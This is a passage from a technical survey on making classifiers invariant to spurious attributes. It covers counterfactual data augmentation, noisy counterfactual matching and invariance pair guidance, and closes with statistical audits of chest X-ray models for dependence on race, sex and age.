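The most serious error is to choose the wrong causal structure, because more data doesn't correct it. In one of Veitch and colleagues' text experiments, a model trained on anti-causal data with the marginal penalty was more sensitive to changes in the attribute than one trained with no penalty. This makes tasks risky when either graph could fit, such as predicting sentiment labels that may come from the writer or a later annotator. A developer can train with each condition and compare the models on a few hand-edited examples, but can't tell from the independence conditions alone which graph is right.

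Errors in the recorded attribute weaken the penalty. Suppose the site records the wrong genre for 20% of films at random. An invariant predictor still satisfies the conditional independence condition, so the penalty remains valid. But among films with the same rating, the difference in predictions between recorded genres is only 28% of the difference between true genres. The squared MMD therefore falls to about 8% of its value with the true genres, and the developer would need a weight more than twelve times as large for the same effect.

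Errors in the recorded genre also weaken weighting. Weights based on the faulty records make the recorded genre independent of the rating, but the true genre still agrees with the rating in 83% of the weighted reviews. Genre therefore still predicts the rating better than wording does, and a model trained with the weights alone would still rely on it. Errors that depend on the text are worse. If software guessed the genre from the review, for example, the recorded genre would partly reflect the writer's style, and the penalty could remove information that the true genre does not affect.

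A model can satisfy any independence condition by ignoring its input. When Veitch and colleagues set the penalty weight too high on a task with sentence pairs, the model gave every pair the same label. With the right condition and unlimited data, this should not happen, because the wording predictor and a constant predictor both have zero penalty and the wording predictor has lower loss. But in a minibatch, the estimated penalty is usually above zero by chance for the wording predictor and exactly zero for the constant one. If the weight is large enough, this noise outweighs the benefit of predicting well. A low penalty is therefore meaningful only together with the accuracy for each combination of label and attribute. If the model has collapsed to a single label, accuracy is zero for some combinations.

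All these methods try to infer from separate examples how a prediction would respond to a change in the attribute. If someone can make that change, even roughly, the predictions before and after it can be compared directly. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for instance, considers the same anti-causal problem but uses a language model to rewrite the attribute in each text at prediction time, so it needs no penalty.

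## Training with counterfactual pairs

Training with counterfactual pairs doesn't require choosing between independence conditions, because an invariant predictor must give both versions of an example the same output whichever causal graph is right. But the pairs are hard to make. Most are approximations, and their errors can reduce accuracy or leave the model dependent on $Z$.

### Where pairs come from

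There are five common sources, each with its own weakness:

| Source | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two measurements | One specimen under two microscopes | Works only if $Z$ belongs to the measurement |
| Human edits | A worker rewrites a review | Slow, and workers repeat the same few edits |
| Rules | A program recolours a digit or swaps "he" and "she" | Misses cues that are not on its list, such as names |
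| Generative models | An image editor changes the gender of a person in a portrait | Changes other things too, and may leave traces |
| Matching | For each photograph, the most similar one with the same label and another background | The two photographs differ in many other ways |

When a pair comes from measuring the same subject on two machines, nobody has to know which features of an image the machine affects. Making a pair by editing an image requires that knowledge, but it can be informal. Bai and colleagues compare collecting pairs to collecting labels. People can supply examples that differ in a spurious feature without being able to describe it mathematically, just as they can label photographs of dogs without being able to define a dog.

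### Extra data or a constraint

A developer can add the new versions to the training set. Let $\hat{x}_i(z)$ be the estimated version of example $i$ with attribute value $z$, and suppose there are $N$ examples and $K$ values. Feder and colleagues minimise the average loss over all versions, each with its original label:

$$\hat{R}_{\mathrm{aug}}(f) = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i} \sum_{z} \ell\big(f(\hat{x}_i(z)), y_i\big).$$

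In the film example, every review now appears once as a comedy and once as a horror film. Genre matches the rating in 50% of the enlarged data instead of 90%, so the classifier with the lowest training error relies on the wording. Weighting gives the same balance, but it depends heavily on the few negative reviews of comedies. Feder and colleagues derive better error bounds for augmentation than for weighting, provided the new versions are accurate.

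An alternative to augmentation is to require $f(x_j) = f(x_j')$ for each pair $j$, or to penalize the difference. A constraint needs no labels for the pairs and can work with few of them. Augmentation has to cover a large share of the data, because examples without a counterfactual version still carry the spurious correlation.

Augmentation and an invariance constraint can produce different predictors when the association isn't purely spurious. In the earlier example, an actor appears in every good comedy and in no other film, so the actor's name still reveals the rating of every comedy in the enlarged data. The best classifier therefore uses the actor for comedies and the wording for horror films, which scored 87.5% at both sites. This classifier isn't invariant, so a constraint would exclude it and leave the wording classifier, which scores 75%. Augmentation suits a developer who wants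 accuracy in new settings and can tolerate some dependence on $Z$, while a constraint is better for one who needs invariance for its own sake.

Copying the label also assumes that $Z$ doesn't affect it. This holds for film ratings in the anti-causal graph. When the label is based on helpful votes, a gloomier version of a review might also be shorter and earn fewer votes, so the old label would be wrong for some of the new texts.

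### Pairs that change the label

Much of the early work on text used the opposite kind of edit, which changes the label and as little else as possible. A worker might turn a positive review of a comedy into a negative review of the same film. Adding the edited reviews makes half the reviews of each genre positive, so genre no longer predicts the rating. Such pairs don't directly enforce invariance to genre, because the prediction should differ between the two versions.

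*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) argues that edits that keep the label stop a model from relying on features it should ignore, while edits that change the label make it use features it has overlooked. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) applies both kinds of edit to images. People mark the region that determines the label. Altering that region produces an image without the label, and altering the rest produces an image that keeps it. Training with both was more accurate than earlier methods when spurious correlations no longer held.

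The main experiment on text is by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews without unnecessary changes, which took about five minutes each. They trained the language model BERT on 3,400 reviews, using either only originals or equal numbers of originals and edited versions.

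| Test data | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original IMDb reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Edited IMDb reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

With the edited reviews in its training data, BERT scored 1.7 points lower on the original distribution and 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on the three outside datasets. Across five types of model, the edits improved results in 14 of the 15 outside comparisons. Linear models trained only on the original reviews had treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers left these words in place, so the words no longer predicted sentiment in the combined data.

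*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reached a different conclusion on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik and colleagues had also collected edits of examples from SNLI, a dataset for this task. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 8,300 examples that included these edits and, separately, on five random samples of 8,300 unedited examples. They tested the models on MNLI, which covers the same task with more varied texts.

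The models trained with edits did no better on MNLI than those trained on ordinary examples. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but so did adding ordinary examples. On test sentences ending in "and false is not true", a phrase that doesn't change the answer, models trained with the edits did worse than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited dataset was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, as other researchers had suggested, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data for this task.

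Joshi and He attribute the mixed results to what the workers didn't edit. Suppose every worker reverses the sentiment of a film review by changing its adjectives but leaves the phrase "8 out of 10" in place. The phrase then occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the model learns to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore genre. They prove for a linear model that if the edits cover too little of the useful information, training on them gives a larger error than training without them.

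They sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. A model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, against 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. But it did worse than the ordinary model on edits that replaced a word (67.8% against 75.2%) and on edits that added or removed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%). With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training set covered more types of edit.

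The edits also strengthened a spurious correlation between negation and contradiction that already existed in the ordinary data. On MNLI examples with a negation but no contradiction, the model trained with edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary data.

These findings partly reconcile the earlier two. On SNLI, the edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On MNLI, they made little difference to BERT's accuracy (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT and presumably already recognised many of the features the edits were meant to teach. Label-changing edits therefore seem most useful when data are scarce, the model is weak and the edits are varied. Kaushik and colleagues' sentiment experiments met the first two conditions, and perhaps the third, since a whole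 review offers many ways to reverse its opinion. Current models are much stronger than RoBERTa, so they may gain even less.

Later work tried to make each edit more useful. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used machine-generated rewrites with larger and more varied changes. On sentiment tasks, these sometimes outperformed the human edits, which fits the view that variety matters more than minimal change. *PairCFR* (2024) keeps originals and edits together and applies contrastive learning, which trains a model on comparisons between examples.

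### Errors in generated versions

Feder and colleagues use a language model to rewrite clinical notes as other caregivers would have written them, while keeping the diagnosis the same. A model that only imitates a caregiver's style can add false details. For example, if one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may treat blood pressure figures as part of that caregiver's style and invent them for other patients.

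The method, CATO, therefore gives the rewriter further information $M$ about the patient, such as vital signs, which the final classifier doesn't need. In causal terms, it assumes $X(z) \perp Z \mid M$. Among patients with the same $M$, the assignment of caregivers must be unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written. There are two versions:

- **Matching.** The language model receives the original note and several notes that the target caregiver wrote about similar patients with the same diagnosis. It rewrites the original in their style.
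- **Difference in differences.** This works on vector representations of notes and needs an earlier note for each patient. It measures how the notes of similar patients changed when the target caregiver wrote the later one, and adds that change to the patient's own earlier note.

On clinical notes and partly simulated data, CATO was more accurate under distribution shift than the invariant learning methods Feder and colleagues compared it with. A developer can check part of the assumption by comparing the rewritten notes with real notes the target caregiver wrote about patients with the same $M$. A clear difference means that the rewriter is failing, but no comparison can reveal a factor that $M$ leaves out.

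Even a careful editor can introduce a bias by guessing how a text came about. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of predicting whether a product review is helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as $Z$. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. A sarcastic reviewer writes cheerfully about a product they dislike and neutrally about one they like. If half of each type like the product, 10% of cheerful reviews come from sarcastic reviewers who dislike it.

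An editor who receives a cheerful review will assume that its writer was pleased and will produce an angry version. If the writer was a sarcastic critic, the correct counterfactual is neutral. This editing never pairs cheerful reviews with neutral ones, so if neutral reviews are rare in the training data, the model can still treat a neutral tone as informative. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely background, as the editor does here, never imposes too much invariance and sometimes imposes too little. They propose producing a version for every likely background.

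An edit can also fail to change $Z$. Suppose a program tries to change the genre of every review in the film example but leaves the old genre recognisable in 30% of them. Genre then agrees with the rating in 62% of the enlarged data instead of 50%. Wording agrees in 75%, so the most accurate classifier still relies on wording. It would rely on genre again only if more than 62.5% of the edits failed. A constraint is even less sensitive to this error, because an unchanged pair contributes nothing to it.

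Traces of the editing are more dangerous. BERT could distinguish the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues from the originals 77.3% of the time. In the film example, genre agrees with the rating in 90% of original reviews and 10% of edited copies. A model that detects the copies can therefore follow genre in the originals and reverse it in the copies. If it detected them more than about 81% of the time, this strategy would predict ratings in the enlarged data more accurately than the wording does. With perfect detection, its predictions would also agree on every pair, so neither a constraint nor a test with the same editing program would reveal the problem. In use, where every review is an original, the model would follow genre. Having the program rewrite both versions should reduce this risk, because both would then carry the same traces.

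### Noisy counterfactual matching

Bai and colleagues designed a method for a small number of imperfect pairs, noisy counterfactual matching (NCM). It trains a linear classifier, which scores an input $x$ by $\theta^\top x$. Two versions of an example get the same score if $\theta^\top(x - x') = 0$, so the classifier has to ignore the direction in which they differ. The procedure has four steps:

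1. For each of $k$ pairs, compute the difference $x_j - x_j'$, and put the differences side by side in a matrix.
2. Compute the matrix's singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the differences are largest.
3. Keep the top $r$ directions as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{Q}_r$.
4. Remove these directions from every training input by replacing $x$ with $(I - \tilde{Q}_r\tilde{Q}_r^\top)x$, and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

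If the pairs had no errors, the classifier could ignore every difference within them. But errors point in all directions, so with enough noisy pairs, ignoring every difference would leave no directions for prediction. Keeping only the top $r$ directions relies on the spurious change being larger and more consistent than the errors.

A case with two features can be worked by hand. Let the input be $(c, g)$, where $c$ is $+1$ for favourable wording and $-1$ for unfavourable, and $g$ is $+1$ for comedy and $-1$ for horror. A perfect pair differs by $(0, 2)$. Suppose that we have two imperfect pairs whose edits also shifted the wording slightly, in opposite directions:

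$$\tilde{\Delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta}\tilde{\Delta}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are the square roots of the diagonal entries, 2.83 for the genre direction and 0.28 for the wording direction. The choice of $r$ decides which features remain:

| $r$ | Directions removed | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
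|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | Genre | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | Genre and wording | 50% | 50% |

The errors cancelled here because they had opposite signs. If every change to comedy also made the wording more favourable by 0.5, each difference would be $(0.5, 2)$, and more pairs wouldn't help. With $r = 1$ the classifier would have to satisfy $0.5\,\theta_c + 2\,\theta_g = 0$, so the weight on genre would be $\theta_g = -\theta_c/4$, where $\theta_c$ is the weight on wording. Its predictions would still follow the wording, but its scores would vary with genre.

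### The error bound

For linear models, Bai and colleagues bound the loss in a new domain. They assume that domains differ only in features that do not cause the label. Let $m$ be the number of spurious directions that change, and let $s$ be the smaller of $r$ and $m$. For logistic regression,

$$\text{test loss} \;\leq\; \text{training loss} \;+\; \lVert\theta\rVert \sqrt{\lambda_1 d^2 + \lambda_{s+1}}.$$

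Here $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ measure how far the new domain shifts along each spurious direction, and $d$ is the distance between the estimated directions and the true ones. The second term therefore covers spurious information that the classifier can still use because NCM estimated a direction badly or didn't remove it.

If $r$ is too small, $\lambda_{s+1}$ is the shift along the largest spurious direction still in the data. ERM is the extreme case, with $r = 0$. Its second term is $\lVert\theta\rVert\sqrt{\lambda_1}$, which grows with the size of the shift. If $r$ is larger than $m$, $\lambda_{s+1}$ is zero, but the classifier also loses useful directions and the training loss rises. Errors in the pairs increase $d$ and do more harm when the spurious differences are barely distinguishable from the rest. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that NCM will beat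 ERM on a particular shift.

Perfect pairs that cover all $m$ spurious directions make the test loss equal to the training loss, and $m$ pairs can be enough because each can remove one direction. In a simulation with 100 features, 20 of them spurious, 20 perfect pairs gave the same accuracy as training on the test domain. Small errors in the pairs did not affect accuracy, but larger ones lowered it. With real image features, the number of spurious directions is unknown. On Colored MNIST, 32 pairs were too few and 128 gave stable results.

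### Results on image features

Bai and colleagues applied NCM to three datasets, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, whose weights they kept fixed. In Colored MNIST, each pair shows the same digit in both colours. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in training 95% of water birds appear over water and 95% of land birds over land. The researchers replaced the exceptions with 240 edited copies of other training images and paired each copy with its original. Every method trained on the copies, so NCM's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds can't come from extra images. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the test uses the style left out of training. It has no counterfactual pairs, so the researchers matched images from different styles.

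Bai and colleagues compared NCM with LISA, which blends training examples that share a label or a domain, and with MatchDG, the method from *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020). MatchDG learns which examples from different domains to pair and penalises differences between their features. In that paper's experiments on rotated pictures of clothes, with three training domains, MatchDG reached 43.8% accuracy, against 38.4% for random pairs. For their comparison, Bai and colleagues applied MatchDG's penalty to the same pairs that NCM used. The table shows results with settings chosen on data from the training distribution, as a developer would have to do.

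| Method | Colored MNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | PACS, average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.3% | 78.1% | 93.7% |
| LISA | 69.3% | 72.2% | 93.7% |
| MatchDG penalty, edited pairs | 18.1% | 53.6% | – |
| MatchDG penalty, nearest-neighbour pairs | 21.7% | 41.1% | 95.3% |
| NCM, edited pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% | – |
| NCM, nearest-neighbour pairs | 64.9% | 52.1% | 95.3% |
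| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% | 65.3% |

NCM with the best available pairs beat ERM on all three datasets, but the gain was large only on Colored MNIST, where LISA matched it without counterfactual pairs. Enforcing invariance also lowered accuracy on the training distribution, from 85.2% to 74.0% on Colored MNIST and from 88.5% to 86.4% on Waterbirds. On PACS, the MatchDG penalty did as well as NCM with the same nearest-neighbour pairs, so the gain there seems to come from the matching rather than the choice of directions.

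The quality of the pairs mattered more than the method. Randomly paired images differ in content as well as style, so NCM removes directions that the classifier needs. With these pairs, it scored 28 points below ERM on PACS. Nearest neighbours worked on Colored MNIST, where digits of one class look alike, but on Waterbirds they were 26 points worse than ERM. Birds of one class vary a lot in shape and plumage, so the nearest image over another background often shows a very different bird. Developers without true pairs therefore can't assume that matching is a safe substitute.

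The large gap between NCM and the MatchDG penalty on Colored MNIST probably has to do with how the settings were chosen. When the researchers chose them on data from the test distribution, the penalty reached 67.2% and NCM 71.4%. Models that use colour score better on ordinary validation data, so choosing settings on those data favours a weak penalty. NCM is less affected because every setting the researchers tried removed at least two directions. The choice of $r$ still matters. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as $r$ increased, while accuracy on the training distribution stayed stable until $r$ reached about 128.

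Bai and colleagues also trained whole networks with a penalty on the difference between paired features. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.7% to 87.2%, or to 90.0% when combined with extra weight on rare groups. These figures are optimistic because the training checkpoint was chosen using data from the shifted distribution. In a test on rotated digits, each pair showed the same digit upright and turned by 45 degrees. Accuracy on digits turned by 90 degrees rose from 60.5% to 83.3%, so the benefit extended beyond the rotations in the pairs.

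### Invariance Pair Guidance

A fixed penalty weight has to work for all of training, but a model may depend on $Z$ strongly at one stage and hardly at all later. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) lets the strength of the push toward invariance vary. Each training step makes two updates. The first moves the model's features closer together within each pair and keeps examples of different classes apart, so that the model can't make the pairs match by giving all inputs the same features. The second reduces the ordinary prediction loss.

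The size of the second update depends on $\delta$, the share of pairs in the current batch for which the model predicts different classes. Let $g_C$ be the gradient of the pair loss and $g_T$ the gradient of the prediction loss. With a threshold $\tau$ and a fraction $\alpha < 1$, the method sets

$$\lVert g_T \rVert = \alpha \lVert g_C \rVert \;\text{ if } \delta \geq \tau, \qquad \lVert g_T \rVert \leq 2 \lVert g_C \rVert \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

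The model thus learns the task more slowly whenever too many pairs disagree. Surner and colleagues prove that the disagreement eventually falls below the threshold if the pair loss is convex and smooth, which it generally isn't for a neural network.

On Colored MNIST the method reached 72.8%, close to the 73.1% of a model trained on grey digits. Surner and colleagues compare this with 69.3% for NCM and attribute the difference to nonlinear dependence that NCM can't remove. But they chose their settings using data from the shifted distribution, and NCM reached 71.4% when its settings were chosen that way. The two methods also used different networks, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

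The method's best result was on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph has the expected background. Weighting can't help there, because the training set has no exceptions to weight. With 124 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, against 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for the best alternative. Some of the gain may come simply from the pairs including birds on unexpected backgrounds, which ERM's training data lacked.

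A harder task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, without relying on gender. An image-editing model changed the gender of people in up to 1,208 training photographs, but the edited images often had different hairstyles too and looked slightly different from real photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Strict thresholds worked best on digits and birds, but a threshold of about 0.5 worked better with these pairs because a stricter one interfered with learning the task. Group robust optimisation, which uses recorded gender instead of pairs, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%. A developer with reliable records of the attribute may therefore do better to use them than to generate portraits.

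## Checking whether a trained model is invariant

A developer can check a trained model by testing the independence condition again on held-out data. If the predictions violate the right condition for the causal graph, the model isn't invariant. Passing the test doesn't prove invariance, because the model may still depend on the spurious attribute $Z$ for any number of individual examples. A low penalty at the end of training doesn't prove it either, nor does agreement on the pairs the model trained on.

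### What ordinary data leave open

Fawkes and Evans demonstrate this with a binary attribute $Z$ and a binary output, where $Z$ influences the output and the two share no cause. With everything else about an example held fixed, the output is a function of $Z$ alone. Only four such functions exist, so every example belongs to one of four types:

| Type of example | Output if $Z=0$ | Output if $Z=1$ | Does switching $Z$ change the output? |
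|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Follows $Z$ | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Reverses $Z$ | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The data contain only one output per example, so they reveal the share of 1s for each value of $Z$ but not anybody's type. Suppose the output is independent of $Z$ and equals 1 half the time. Let $\lambda$ be the share of examples of the type "always 0". To match the data, the type "always 1" must also have share $\lambda$, and each of the other two must have share $\tfrac12 - \lambda$. The share of cases that stay the same when $Z$ is switched is then

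$$P\big(\hat{Y}(0) = \hat{Y}(1)\big) = 2\lambda, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \tfrac12 .$$

The parameter $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and every value produces exactly the same data. The output is invariant at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and flips every time at $\lambda = 0$, as in the earlier example with two coins.

When the output is rarely 1, its frequency alone limits how many predictions can change if $Z$ is switched. If the output is 1 in 10% of cases, at least 80% of predictions must stay the same. But even then, every positive prediction could turn negative.

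The film example has the same problem. The wording predictor is invariant there only because we assumed that genre has no effect on wording. Suppose instead that half the reviewers of good films would praise the film whatever its genre, a quarter only if it were a comedy, and a quarter only if it were a horror film. Suppose reviewers of bad films differ in the corresponding way. Wording still agrees with the rating in 75% of reviews of each genre, so the data look the same and the predictor still satisfies $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. But changing the genre would flip its prediction for half of all reviews.

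This difference may not matter for accuracy. In an anti-causal problem, compatible domains differ only in how often each genre occurs with each rating. If the predictions have the same distribution for both genres given the rating, changing the mix of genres can't affect accuracy. The wording predictor scores 75% in every compatible domain under either story. A developer who wants only stable accuracy can rely on the independence condition in this case, as long as the graph is right. Certifying invariance matters more to someone who has promised that no individual's result depends on $Z$.

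Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences implies any bound on the share of cases that stay the same, and that this also holds for any non-constant predictor with a binary output. They also show that among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over them would have zero probability of being invariant. In the four-type example, only one value of $\lambda$ makes the model invariant.

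Their earlier result shows that in almost all discrete causal models, invariant functions use only variables that $Z$ does not affect. This can be used to check a model without any data. A bank with a table of named inputs can go through the columns and identify which ones the attribute influences. If it influences all of them, the only invariant predictors are almost always constants.

This result is harder to apply to text and images. Fawkes and Evans give an exception in which $Z$ adds 2 to a number and the output depends only on whether the number is odd or even, so $Z$ affects the number but never the output. If $Z$ sometimes added 3 instead, the invariance would disappear, which is why such cases have measure zero. But a review is arguably a case of this kind, because genre changes the text but may leave some aspects of it, such as general praise, the same. Real causal models aren't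 drawn at random, so the result is a reason to doubt a claim of invariance that rests on independence alone, but it doesn't prove that useful invariant predictors of text are impossible.

### Assumptions that make a guarantee possible

Quinzan and colleagues base their training method on a sufficient criterion under which an independence implies invariance. This doesn't contradict the points above, because they use a different definition of invariance and different assumptions.

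| | Fawkes and Evans | Quinzan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | The output for each example | The distribution of outputs among examples with the same observed values $W$ |
| What the prediction is independent of | $Z$, given an adjustment set | $Z$ and $W$ together, given an adjustment set |
| Unobserved noise | Unrestricted | The observed values determine the noise behind the variables in $W$ other than $Z$ |
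| Conclusion | No bound on invariance | Invariance |

The weaker definition is not enough by itself. Fawkes and Evans show that invariance in distribution is equivalent to an ordinary independence when the observed values form a valid adjustment set. If those values include a variable through which $Z$ influences the output, their negative results generally apply again. Quinzan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the noise can be recovered, which is true, for example, if each variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term.

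In the two-coin example, the output is independent of $Z$, so it passes the usual test. But if the observed values include a feature that records whether the coins differ, the output depends on that feature and correctly fails the stronger test of Quinzan and colleagues.

However, the criterion also requires the right causal graph and a record of every variable in the adjustment set. To apply it to the two graphs of Veitch and colleagues, Quinzan and colleagues have to assume that $Y$ and $Z$ have no common cause, which rules out one of the main sources of spurious association. They agree that invariance is generally untestable from observational data. In their simulations, predictions tended to be more invariant when their dependence measure, HSCIC, was lower, so they suggest using it as a proxy. This is reasonable for comparing models on data that resemble the simulations, but the developer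 can't check whether the data do.

### Measures that compare versions

A developer who has both versions of an example, or a good approximation, can directly measure how much the model depends on $Z$. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted probability of the positive class, $\tau$ the decision threshold, and $x_i(z)$ the version of example $i$ with attribute value $z$. The developer chooses a distribution $q$ over the values $z$, such as one that weights them equally.

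The flip rate is the share of decisions that change:

$$S_{\text{flip}} = \frac1N \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) > \tau] \neq \mathbf{1}[g(x_i(z)) > \tau]\big\}\Big].$$

The mean change in predicted probability compares two particular values and keeps the sign:

$$D = \frac1N \sum_i \big[g(x_i(z')) - g(x_i(z))\big].$$

The variance across counterfactuals, the VCF of the earlier experiments, measures how widely the predictions for one example are spread:

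$$\mathrm{VCF} = \frac1N \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{z \sim q}\big[g(x_i(z))\big].$$

Quinzan and colleagues show that VCF is zero for a deterministic predictor exactly when the predictor is invariant in their sense. The flip rate and the mean change can both be zero even when the predictor depends on $Z$. The table gives four cases with a binary attribute. The flip rate is for switching the attribute, and VCF weights the attribute's two values equally.

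| Predictor | Flip rate | Mean change | VCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for comedies, 10% for horror | 100% | 80 points | 0.16 |
| Wording and genre, when genre is the weaker evidence | 0% | 31 points | 0.024 |
| Two coins | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Wording only | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the earlier classifier trained on data where genre agreed with only 70% of the ratings. Its decisions always follow the wording, so the flip rate does not reflect a change of 31 percentage points in every prediction. The mean change does not detect the two coins, because the flips go in both directions and cancel out.

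VCF detects both but is hard to interpret. Its square root is easier because it gives the typical spread in probability, which is 0.16 for the second row, or 16 percentage points either side of the average. The numbers also depend on $q$. If $q$ includes the example's real attribute value, the version with that value is the original, so its prediction can't flip, and the first predictor's flip rate falls from 100% to 50%.

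### A statistical test for medical images

Nobody has an X-ray of the same patient with a different race or sex, so an audit of a medical model has to generate one. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, turned this into a hypothesis test for finished models. The test needs only the model's predictions and works as follows:

1. Train an image generator that compresses each X-ray into a code and can rebuild an image from the code and a chosen attribute value.
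2. Train a further network to shift the code until it contains as little information as possible about the attribute.
3. For each test image, generate one version per attribute value and run the diagnostic model on all of them.
4. Compare the resulting predictions with a paired t-test, which asks whether an average difference is larger than chance would explain. A p-value below 5% counts as evidence of dependence.

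Ma and colleagues first tried the test on synthetic data, where they knew the true counterfactuals. They trained 1,000 classifiers and sorted them by the share of cases in which changing the attribute left the average prediction the same. The test flagged 96.1% of the classifiers with a share below 80%, and 22.0% of the others. They then tested 100 chest X-ray classifiers on each of two public datasets, with self-reported race as the attribute. The figures were 96.3% and 15.3% on CheXpert, and 95.7% and 14.7% on MIMIC-CXR.

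Ma and colleagues call the lower figures false alarms, but some of the alarms may be correct, because a classifier with a share of 85% isn't fully invariant. The results on real X-rays are also weaker evidence than those on synthetic data, because there were no true counterfactuals to compare with. The researchers instead estimated each classifier's invariance using the generator's own codes, so an error in the generator could affect both the test and the estimate used to judge it.

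For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran the same t-test on demographic parity, which is the marginal independence condition, and on equality of opportunity, which compares groups with the same true label. Both tests often missed strongly dependent classifiers, and their rejection rates sometimes rose as the classifiers became more invariant. This is roughly what we would expect from the results of Fawkes and Evans.

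The quality of the generator matters in two opposite ways. If an edit fails to change the attribute, a biased model will look invariant. If it also changes the anatomy, a model that correctly responds to anatomy will look biased. Ma and colleagues ran several checks:

- A separate classifier recognised the intended racial group in 89% to 94% of the generated images.
- Classifiers trained to distinguish generated images from real ones did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.
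- Classifiers that could distinguish two racial groups almost perfectly in real X-rays (AUROC of at least 0.96) fell to between 0.55 and 0.59 when converted images replaced one of the groups.

None of these checks establishes that a converted image shows the same disease as the original. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists also inspect the images. Removing the second step of the procedure made the test flag more of the nearly invariant classifiers, so separating attribute from anatomy seems to matter a great deal.

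A p-value also depends on the number of images, so it doesn't measure how large a change is. With enough images, a change of a tenth of a percentage point will be statistically significant, while a large change may not be if there are few images. A t-test compares averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. An audit should therefore report the flip rate and VCF alongside the test.

### Sixteen X-rays per patient

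Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, also generate chest X-rays, but they measure how dependence on the attribute affects the model's errors. For each patient they produce 16 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. The model predicts whether the patient has a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. With $\bar p_i$ as the average prediction over a patient's 16 versions, the two main measures are

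$$R_{\text{CM}} = \frac1N \sum_i \ell(\bar p_i, y_i), \qquad R_{\text{IE}} = \frac1N \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\ell(g(x_i(z)), y_i)\big].$$

The marginal risk $R_{\text{CM}}$ averages the predictions over a patient's counterfactual versions and then computes the loss. The expected risk $R_{\text{IE}}$ computes the loss for each version first and then averages. Suppose a model gives a sick patient a 90% chance of disease as a man and 30% as a woman. The average prediction is 60%, so the marginal risk for this patient is 0.51 with cross-entropy loss. The expected risk is higher, 0.65, because the loss on the 30% prediction is computed before averaging. Ibrahim and colleagues also define a tail risk, the average loss over the worst versions of each patient. If only the worst version is counted, the tail risk for this patient is 1.20.

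To test whether these measures detect bias, they built models with known differences in bias. Starting from an ordinary model, they created three increasing levels of bias in each of three ways: raising the predicted log-odds for women, training on data in which sex was associated with disease, and training on data in which age was associated with disease. This gives nine steps from a less biased model to a more biased one, and a good measure should indicate more bias at each step. The table shows the number of steps at which each measure did so, averaged over three runs.

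| Training and test data | Ordinary risk | Marginal risk | Expected risk | Worst version only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 6.33 | 8.33 | 8.66 | 7.33 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.00 | 8.33 | 8.00 | 7.33 |
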